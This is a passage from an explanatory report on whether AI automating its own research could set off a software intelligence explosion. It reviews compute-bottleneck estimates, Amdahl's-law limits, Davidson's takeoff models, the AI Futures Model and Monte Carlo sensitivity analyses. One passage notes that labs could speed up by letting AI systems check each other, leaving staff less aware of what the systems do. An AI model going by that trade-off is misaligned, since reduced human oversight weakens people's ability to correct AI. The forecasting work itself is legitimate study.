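| 0.91 | −0.1 | 22× | 1,024× | 58× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 12× | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8× | 4× | 2.3× |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× | 2× | 1.5× |

Lowering σ from 0.83 to 0.67 reduces the ceiling from 32 to 4, which is the difference between making a month's progress in a day and making it in a week. The weight matters almost as much. At a σ of 0.83, raising it from a half to two thirds cuts the ceiling by about three quarters. If researchers also duplicate each other's work, the ceiling falls further, and a λ of 0.5 reduces it from 32 to 5.7.

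A ceiling rules out endless acceleration but allows a temporary jump. If σ is 0.83 and the weights are equal, progress starts at 12 times the old pace. Once software has become 100 times as efficient, the same chips run 100 times as many researchers, but research effort rises only from 12 to 21 times its old level. Ideas have also become harder to find, at a rate measured by β. If β is 0.25, as in Forethought's calculation, progress is still almost seven times as fast as before automation. If β is about 1, as Chan and colleagues assume, progress has fallen to a fifth of the old pace.

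### The discount on r

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r > 1. If σ equals 1, it becomes

r × (1 − w) > 1

because only the labour part of research effort grows. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

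Ho and Whitfill applied the middle condition to their own estimates of r, again using compute's share of research spending for w. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, a compute share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity, and covers a wider range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use two thirds as their central value for w, which cuts every estimate of r to a third of its original value. The central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Even the top of the 90% interval for language models falls from 3.2 to just under 1.1.

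The discount depends heavily on compute's share. After the discount, an r of 1.9 stays above 1 if the share is less than 47%, but an r of 1.2 does so only if the share is below 17%. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter to account for fixed experiment compute. With Ho and Whitfill's discount, their final r would be about 0.5 rather than 1.2.

The spending share is also an indirect measure of how much compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues show that the share equals the importance of compute if a lab gets its research done as cheaply as possible. Otherwise, the share reflects the lab's belief about the value of compute, which may be wrong.

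### What AI companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their equation, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If a company responds by using far more compute per employee, it can probably replace one with the other fairly easily.

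This method gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that companies used about six times as much compute per employee when wages doubled relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

But that version of the model assumes that a given amount of compute is as useful for research when the largest models are huge as when they are small. Researchers may instead need experiments close in size to the largest model, because small tests miss effects that appear only at scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaces compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

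number of experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to full-size ones. If a company has equal compute for research and training, it has enough compute for one full-size experiment, or for 1,000 experiments if a test at a thousandth of the size is just as informative. Better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments, because they improve the experiments and the full-size training run in the same proportion.

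In this version, models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

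With equal weights and 2,000 times the labour, a σ of 2.58 would make research about 650 times as fast, while a σ of zero would leave the pace unchanged. The gap between the two estimates of σ is too large to be statistical error. Even including doubts about the data, the 95% intervals run from about 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute version and up to about 0.7 for the experiment version. The speed-up therefore depends mostly on whether researchers need near-full-size experiments.

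Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The experiment version gave a σ below 0.2 every time, but the compute version's results varied more. With data from 2020 onwards, its σ fell to 1.49, with a standard error of more than 0.6. Calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89. At that value, the ceiling is about 325 with equal weights, or 30 with a compute weight of two thirds.

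The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption is a serious problem for the experiment version because it keeps the number of experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so some of the near-zero result may come from the assumption rather than from what companies did.

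The ratio is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias either estimate of σ if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

Whitfill and Wu see merit in each version. The compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, and it changes σ greatly. In their later work with Cunningham and colleagues, they describe the findings as inconclusive.

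A lab could settle much of this by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, though less so with AI labour instead of people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could at least ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either one, σ is probably low.

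Labs' spending on AI labour may also become evidence about σ. As AI labour gets cheaper, a lab should spend a larger share of its budget on it if σ is above 1, and a smaller share if σ is below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A high σ could explain some of this growth, but the models had also become able to do more of the work, which would raise the share at any σ.

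### Reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, the case for a low value relied on data from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about five if the two inputs have equal weights. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) expects compute to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than machinery is in a factory.

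Experiments need less compute as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability and twice as many artificial researchers. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. This argument fails if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest model and that model keeps growing in ability. Davidson doubts that researchers need such large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer near-full-size experiments each year, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. A commenter replied that individual labs may have kept up their own number of large experiments by spending more.

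A lab with abundant labour could also get more from each experiment. It could design tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn to extrapolate from smaller models. Some improvements, such as better tools for AI agents, hardly need large experiments. Davidson argues that a lab needs only one good route to better AI that doesn't depend on scarce compute, whereas the formula assumes that a shortage of either input holds back every route.

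The factory estimates only cover adding more workers, but artificial researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Economists also find higher values of σ over longer periods, because firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

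In the comments on Davidson's post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that history is hard to reconcile with a low σ. The compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour grew by three or four. If σ were well below 1, one of the two should have become so scarce that adding more of the other was almost useless, but labs still pay heavily for both. Davidson finds this argument convincing against the compute version but less so against the experiment version, because the number of near-full-size experiments has changed much less.

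Greenblatt also imagines an OpenAI whose staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than its current median employee. If that company would make progress at a tenth of the speed, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly today's level. Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against the experiment version. A defender could reply that today's researchers already ask for more compute, while the slower company might not need more.

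Other evidence suggests that large experiments matter. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most compute to find and test. This fits the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Barnett's count of improvements that needed little compute suggests that large experiments matter less. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They think the available data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

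Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, but neither of Whitfill and Wu's main intervals includes any value in that range. Davidson also thinks the difference between 0.83 and 1 matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But in the table above, 2,000 times the labour makes research 12 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 45 times as fast if σ is 1. A shortage of compute could therefore remove almost three quarters of the initial speed-up, though a 12-fold pace would still be a large jump. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware.

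### Tasks that AI cannot do

Human labour could become the scarce input if AI can't do all of the research. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to this problem. If AI does a fraction f of the work S times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project can go at most 10 times as fast. If AI can do 99 days' worth, people need only 1 day, and the limit rises to 100 times as fast.

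| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

If AI is already fast and does 90% of the work, making it even faster hardly speeds up research, but automating another few per cent of the work helps a lot. The maximum speed-up is much lower at today's level of automation. At Anthropic in August 2026, AI did 26% of the work on its own. If it did that share instantly and people did the rest unaided, research would speed up by only about a third. In practice AI also helps people with their share, so the true speed-up could be larger.

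Amdahl's law assumes that every task takes a fixed amount of work. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows a lab to make up for weak results on one task with better results on another. The lab can also move its research budget to the tasks that still need people. If AI becomes infinitely productive at its share of the tasks, Jones's equation gives a limit of

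(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1 − s))

where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If s is zero, tasks can't replace each other at all, and the limits are again 10 and 100. If s is 0.5, they rise to 100 and 10,000. AI might, for example, run so many simulations that people need to do fewer physical tests. So knowing that AI does 90% of the tasks isn't enough to predict the speed-up.

The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, the subject of one of Tadepalli's two conditions. Under Amdahl's law, raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 95% halves the human share and doubles the limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses economic models in which the tasks hardest to improve keep growth from exploding. It also describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that this result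 covers AI that improves both software and hardware, and that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

The last human task may be checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining human oversight could hold back growth. This limit is partly a choice, because a lab could go faster by letting AI systems check each other, though its staff would then know less about what the systems were doing.

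Even a lab with plenty of chips and no tasks left for humans would have to wait for its experiments to finish. The longest training runs now take three months or more, and extra chips don't necessarily shorten them. Labs could reduce the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either would shorten the wait.

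More researchers can usefully work at once as labs develop better ways to divide and coordinate their work. In Trammell's model, the usual condition on r still holds if these methods improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress, but the pace doesn't keep rising.

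## Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to test a forecast is to hold every input at its central value, move one from the low end of its range to the high end, and record how the result changes. Repeating this for each input ranks the inputs by how much they affect the result. If the forecast is a yes-or-no answer, such as whether progress keeps accelerating, the test can also find each input's *flip value*, the point at which the answer changes. An input deserves more research if its flip value lies inside its plausible range.

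Davidson and Houlden calculate r, the returns to research effort, by multiplying 1.4 by five factors to get 1.2. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Lowering any one of the six numbers by a sixth while keeping the others fixed would bring r down to 1.

| Input | Central value | Flip value | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting r | 1.4 | 1.17 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| More capable models | 2 | 1.67 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
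| Improvements after pretraining | 1.45 | 1.21 | None |
| Fixed compute for experiments | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.33, from OpenAI's spending |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.25, from retrained designs |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 0.7 | 0.58 | None |

In a product like this, every flip value is the same percentage away from its central value, so the ranking depends only on how uncertain each input is. The range of the factor for more capable models stops just short of its flip value, but varying the starting r or either of the two hardware factors alone could change the answer.

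### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Most forecasting models do more than multiply their inputs together, so analysts have to rerun them to see how each input affects the result. An early example is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, where "takeoff" means the transition from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks.

The model's first main input is the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The second main input is the gap between 20% and full automation, about 4 orders of magnitude, which puts 20% automation at 10^32 operations. The rest of the curve is calculated from these two numbers. The model assumes that the distance from the first automated tasks to 20% is half that gap, so AI starts to automate tasks at about 10^30 operations.

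The largest training run moves along this curve as software improves, chips get cheaper and developers spend more. Growth speeds up when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, because Davidson expects investors to "wake up" to its value at about that point. The share of the world's chips used for the largest run then triples every year until it reaches a cap. Annual growth in hardware research spending rises from about 4% to 17%, and annual growth in the number of software researchers rises from 20% to 25%. Each doubling of cumulative research effort produces about five doublings of computing per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

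AI also speeds up its own development. Larger training runs let it take over more research tasks, and better software and chips let developers run more copies on each task. Automating half of the tasks makes research two to eight times as productive, depending on how many copies run and how much the remaining human tasks slow the work. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of Davidson's full study, AI contributes more to the growth of research than extra human investment once it can do about a quarter of the tasks, or somewhat more if human tasks are a serious bottleneck.

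### Which inputs moved the takeoff most

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the code and several sets of results, including a table of how important each input is. Epoch AI says this table comes from a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

The gap is probably the most important input for the speed of takeoff. In the simple version of the model, the best-guess gap of 4 OOMs takes about eight years to cross, while a gap of 2 OOMs takes two or three. Halving the gap cuts the time by more than half because a developer can cross roughly the first OOM quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips, and that OOM is a larger fraction of the smaller gap.

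The evidence about the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggest about 2 OOMs. If AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds but needed month-long examples for the rest, the gap would be more than 5 OOMs.

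The speed of software progress matters too. Davidson assumed that software for training advanced AI doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years, and calculated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years and shorten the takeoff. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later found a doubling time of about eight months for language models. The amount of compute needed to run an AI system hardly matters, because developers nearly always have enough by the time they can train the system. The physical limits of hardware also make little difference unless they are very close.

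The *Takeoff speeds report* also tests in five scenarios what happens if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy. Three use best guesses but differ in how long full automation takes to arrive. The other two set the inputs to favour a fast takeoff (aggressive) or a slow one (conservative).

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 12.8 years |
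| Medium timeline | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Long timeline | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 47.9 years |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 19.5 years |

Removing AI automation adds six months to takeoff in one scenario and 48 years in another. In the medium scenario, automation saves nine years, but that figure is a poor guide to most of the other scenarios. In the aggressive scenario, takeoff lasts less than a year even without automation, so the conclusion that it will be fast doesn't depend on the feedback loop.

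### Why a smaller gap can delay full automation

A smaller gap makes takeoff faster, but it can also make full automation arrive later. Suppose full automation still takes 10^36 operations and the gap shrinks from 4 orders of magnitude to 2. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs 10^34 operations instead of 10^32, and automating the first tasks takes 10^33 instead of 10^30. Investors therefore start increasing their spending later, and AI starts to help with research later. Developers have to make most of the progress toward 10^36 at the earlier, slower pace, and the faster progress at the end doesn't make up for the delay.

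This result depends on holding the requirement for full automation fixed. An analyst could instead hold the requirement for 20% automation fixed at 10^32. A gap of 2 OOMs would then put the requirement for full automation at 10^34, a hundred times lower than before. Takeoff would again be faster, but full automation would probably arrive earlier rather than later.

Evidence about only the hardest tasks can also wrongly change the model's estimates for the easiest ones, because the model stretches the whole curve in proportion to the gap. Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but nothing changes for the first 20% of tasks. To enter this, a user has to raise the requirement to 10^39 and the gap to 7 OOMs. The easiest tasks then need less compute, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

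Epoch AI also ran the model on 10,000 random draws of its inputs. Full automation arrived before 2100 in 89% of them, with a median date of 2043. An "aggressive" version of this run changed only the probability distribution for the compute that full automation requires. Comparing the two runs tests that input over its whole range instead of at one value.

Lowering the compute requirement for full automation also lowers the maximum gap. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and AI could still do very few tasks. Davidson calculates that if full automation takes 10^36 operations, the gap can be at most about 7.5 OOMs. By the same reasoning, a requirement of 10^30 limits the gap to about 3.7 OOMs, which rules out Davidson's best guess of 4. An analyst who changed only the requirement would therefore test combinations that the model doesn't allow.

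### The AI Futures Model

Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the Full Takeoff Model gives median dates for full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its own model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

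- The first ends with an *automated coder*, AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.
- The second ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which also matches the best human researcher's *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.
- The third ends with *superintelligence*, AI that is further ahead of the best human experts than they are of the median professional. The model requires a lead twice that size at virtually all cognitive tasks.

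In every stage, research effort equals research taste multiplied by the rate at which the lab runs experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and compute, which the model treats as hard to substitute for each other (σ is about 0.87). Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because compute limits the number of experiments. Faster progress then has to come mainly from better taste or more chips.

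### What moves the date of the automated coder

The December version of the model predicts the first stage by extrapolating METR's time horizon. Three inputs matter most: how quickly the horizon doubles today, how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and whether later doublings come faster than earlier ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, expects each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do to come faster than the last, because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length. With his inputs, the automated coder arrived in 2029. Switching to a steady exponential trend and changing nothing else moved the date to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to four months under that exponential trend moved it four years earlier, to 2030.

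In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland, another forecaster, shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon needed for an automated coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland then explained the remaining disagreement by putting his own values into Kokotajlo's version of the model.

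| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| All of Kokotajlo's median inputs | June 2028 |
| With Lifland's doubling time (4.5 months instead of 4) | October 2028 |
| Also with Lifland's required horizon (125 years instead of 1) | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's median inputs | November 2029 |

Two inputs account for nearly all of the difference. Requiring a horizon 125 times as long adds only 14 months. That is about seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each, but later doublings in the model come faster. Lifland made the second change on top of the first, so the order could affect how much of the delay each input appears to cause.

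The required horizon is a guess, so the forecasters looked for another way to predict the date. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates. The simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

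Here, u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which give a wait of 21 months. In the next table, each input changes separately, to show where the wait would pass two years.

| Input | Central value | Alternative | Wait with the alternative | Wait passes two years at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
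| Today's uplift | 2× | 1.04× | 44 months | 1.7× |
| Today's uplift | 2× | 4× | 13 months | 1.7× |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months | 15 months | 5.65 months |
| Uplift of an automated coder | 20× | 32× | 25 months | 29× |

The low value for today's uplift comes from a METR study that probably underestimated it, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The high value comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate it. This input has the widest effect, and it is the only one researchers could measure now. The doubling time has a narrower effect in the table only because its alternative value is close to the central one. A doubling time just 13% longer would push the wait past two years.

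### What moves the time to superintelligence

The most important input by far for the time from automated coder to superintelligence is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo's median for this slope was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Putting Lifland's value into Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the transition from 1 year to 1.75 years.

A version of the threshold for r helps to explain why the slope matters so much. Suppose that compute and coding stay fixed and only research taste improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and let β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research then accelerates if m is greater than β, and each doubling of the pace takes

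2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. In the median case of December 2025, with Lifland's inputs, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. That makes β/m about 1.26, so m would have to rise by 26% for progress to accelerate. Since m is proportional to the slope, the flip value is about 2.65, between the two forecasters' estimates.

The value of m also depends on how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. In the mid-2026 update, Lifland raised this ratio from 3.7 to 4 and the slope to 2.3, after early results from a test of AI research taste. The update also gave a third forecaster's estimates. The table shows the formula's result for each pair of values, with all other inputs kept at Lifland's December values.

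| Estimates | Slope | Top researchers' taste compared with the median | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7× | 120% |
| Lifland, new slope only | 2.3 | 3.7× | 111% |
| Lifland, mid-2026 | 2.3 | 4× | 106% |
| Third forecaster | 2.69 | 4.35× | 92% |
| Kokotajlo | 3.0 | 4× | 89% |

The three forecasters work on the same model and see much the same evidence, yet their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Crossing it matters less to the forecast than it would if hardware stayed fixed, because in the full model a lab keeps getting more chips and can still reach superintelligence when better taste alone isn't enough.

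The slope also explains only part of the difference between the forecasters. In December, Lifland's simulations took a median of about five years to get from automated coder to superintelligence, far longer than the 1.75 years above. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median over random draws and the second comes from a single run of a later version with median inputs. Still, other inputs probably matter a lot when they change together.

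In the published sensitivity analysis, changing any one of several inputs could stretch the transition beyond six and a half years. These inputs include the loss from having a tenth of the compute for experiments, the quality of an automated coder's research taste, and how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. The forecasters' 90% interval for that speed-up runs from 2 to 201. They also changed the model itself in mid-2026, when they began to simulate the training run that a lab needs before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

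### When two inputs have to change together

Changing one input at a time can miss a jump that happens only when two conditions hold together. For example, Whitfill and Wu found that progress on fixed hardware generally keeps accelerating only if both r and σ (the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute) are above 1.

Published estimates fall on both sides of each threshold, at about 0.95 and 1.9 for r in language models and about zero and 2.58 for σ.

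| | σ near 0 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.95 | Fades | Fades |
| r = 1.9 | Fades | Keeps accelerating |

If an analyst takes the two low estimates as central values, raising r alone changes nothing, and neither does raising σ alone. The analyst would find no flip value for either input and rank both as unimportant. Another analyst who started from the two high estimates would find that lowering either input alone can stop the acceleration. The two would reach opposite conclusions about whether the inputs matter, despite using the same model and ranges.

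Other fields have the same problem. A climate study listed in *Sample records for sensitive input parameters*, a collection of research abstracts, varied 27 uncertain inputs to a model of the atmosphere. The researchers first changed each input from a single baseline, then repeated the test from many starting points. The two methods ranked most inputs similarly, but the single-baseline method understated the importance of two inputs that control convection and have nonlinear effects.

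Testing pairs of inputs would catch a jump that needs two conditions, but the number of tests grows quickly. A model with 27 inputs has 351 pairs and 2,925 groups of three. Analysts can instead test only the combinations they have reason to suspect, such as σ and r, or let the other inputs vary at random.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and finds that the original model's conclusions hold up fairly well when simplified. For each value of one input, METR draws all the others at random from their ranges and reports the median year in which AI does 99% of AI research and development. Faster-diminishing returns to software research and slower automation delay that year the most, while the other inputs have modest effects. This ranking doesn't depend on a single baseline, but a median can still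 fail to show a jump that happens in fewer than half of the draws.

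## Drawing all inputs at random together

A *Monte Carlo simulation* varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, runs the model on those values and records the result. After thousands of repeats, the analyst counts how many runs ended in a jump, including jumps that occur only when two inputs are both high.

Davidson and Houlden used this method in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Their simulation starts when an AI company fully automates its research, and the company's compute stays fixed from then on. They wanted to know how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, better software alone could produce in one year or in four months.

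### The simulation loop

The model has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Range | Centre | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 8 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to effective limits | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 | Uniform |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |

The *initial speed-up* is how many times faster software progress becomes on the day of full automation. The last input, p, determines how much faster research goes with more researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^p, so if p is 0.3, progress is 23% faster. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 2 to 4 and 16 to 32.

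Each run goes through the same steps:

1. Draw a value for each input.
2. Divide three months, the assumed recent doubling time of software, by the initial speed-up. This gives the first doubling time.
3. Double the software and add the doubling time to the clock.
4. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
5. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the effective limits.
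6. Go back to step 3.

The three-month doubling time is much shorter than the eight or nine months that Epoch AI estimated for training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden cut that to six months to include improvements after pretraining. They then halved it because they measure software in researcher-equivalents, where a doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings. They also assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. A year of overall progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Three years of overall progress in one year would take 24 doublings.

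With every input set to its central value, the first doubling takes 11 days. Doublings get slightly faster until about the fifteenth, which takes less than nine days. By then r has fallen to 1, so later doublings get slower, and the thirty-fifth takes more than two weeks. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, equivalent to 4.4 years of progress.

### How the ranges were chosen

The initial speed-up depends on how much automation increases research labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then compare several estimates of the effect on software progress, some of them from the *Takeoff Forecast*, the research behind the AI 2027 scenario.

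| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers guess the total effect | 10× |
| The same five guess the effect of each cause separately | 28× |
| AI researchers guess how much a tenth of the compute would slow them down | 21× |
| A simple economic model | 15× |
| AI 2027's analysis of separate causes | 5× for a weaker system, 417× for a stronger one |

In the first row, the five researchers guessed that AI progress as a whole would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled this because only half of that progress comes from software. In the economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Having researchers think 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast, a larger gain because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate work as 30 slower ones might. Multiplying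 the two speedups gives 15.

Davidson and Houlden chose a centre of 8, which is lower than every figure in the table except the 5 for a weaker system. They wanted to be conservative, partly because weaker AI will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation. This is reasonable, but none of the methods gives 8 or shows how large the reduction should be.

The range for r runs from one third of the adjusted image-recognition estimate of 1.2 to three times that estimate. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on p, so its range runs from half their central guess to double it.

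They estimated the distance to effective limits in two stages. The first compares AI with human learning. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in 30 years. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, so AI training could become about 4 orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. They widened this estimate to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

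The second stage estimates how far human learning is from the best possible. The brain has about 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter, so by that standard the brain has far too little data. Davidson and Houlden think fixing this could save a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm another 3 to 30. With a few more factors, the low guesses add up to 4 orders of magnitude and the high guesses to 14, which they cut to 10 because some gains might overlap. The two stages together give 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

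This is the weakest of the four ranges. Gains of this size would be far larger than any measured in AI training. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and found no much larger gain at any level of performance. In the comments on Forethought's post, Lukas Finnveden replied that this measures how little compute labs need to reproduce an old ability, while the simulation depends on how much ability they could get from a fixed amount of compute. Finnveden also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson accepted the point about what Epoch's figure measures, and agreed with another commenter that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range.

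### Results and two variants

In 56% of runs, software alone produced at least three years of progress within one year, and in 17% it produced at least ten. Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants of the model.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
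|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The first variant accounts for the wait while each new model trains. Training time has to halve whenever the pace of research doubles, and the lab uses one doubling of software to do that. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it doubles after six in this variant.

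This hardly changes the results. Progress accelerates more slowly, but it also slows more gradually near the limits, because the lab can let training take longer again. But the variant assumes that a lab can always shorten training. Ord shows that progress can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. For example, if training could never take less than a month, the four-month results could be much lower.

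In the second variant, AI starts by speeding up research by 10%, and its effect grows over five years until it reaches the full initial speed-up. The share of runs with ten years of progress in one year almost doubles, but Davidson and Houlden also changed the inputs. The variant starts earlier, when software is further from its limits and good ideas are easier to find, so they raised the centre of r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the range for the limits to 9–19 years. Davidson explained in the comments that gradual automation with the original inputs would give a slower takeoff, so the increase comes from the new inputs.

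### What the feedback contributes

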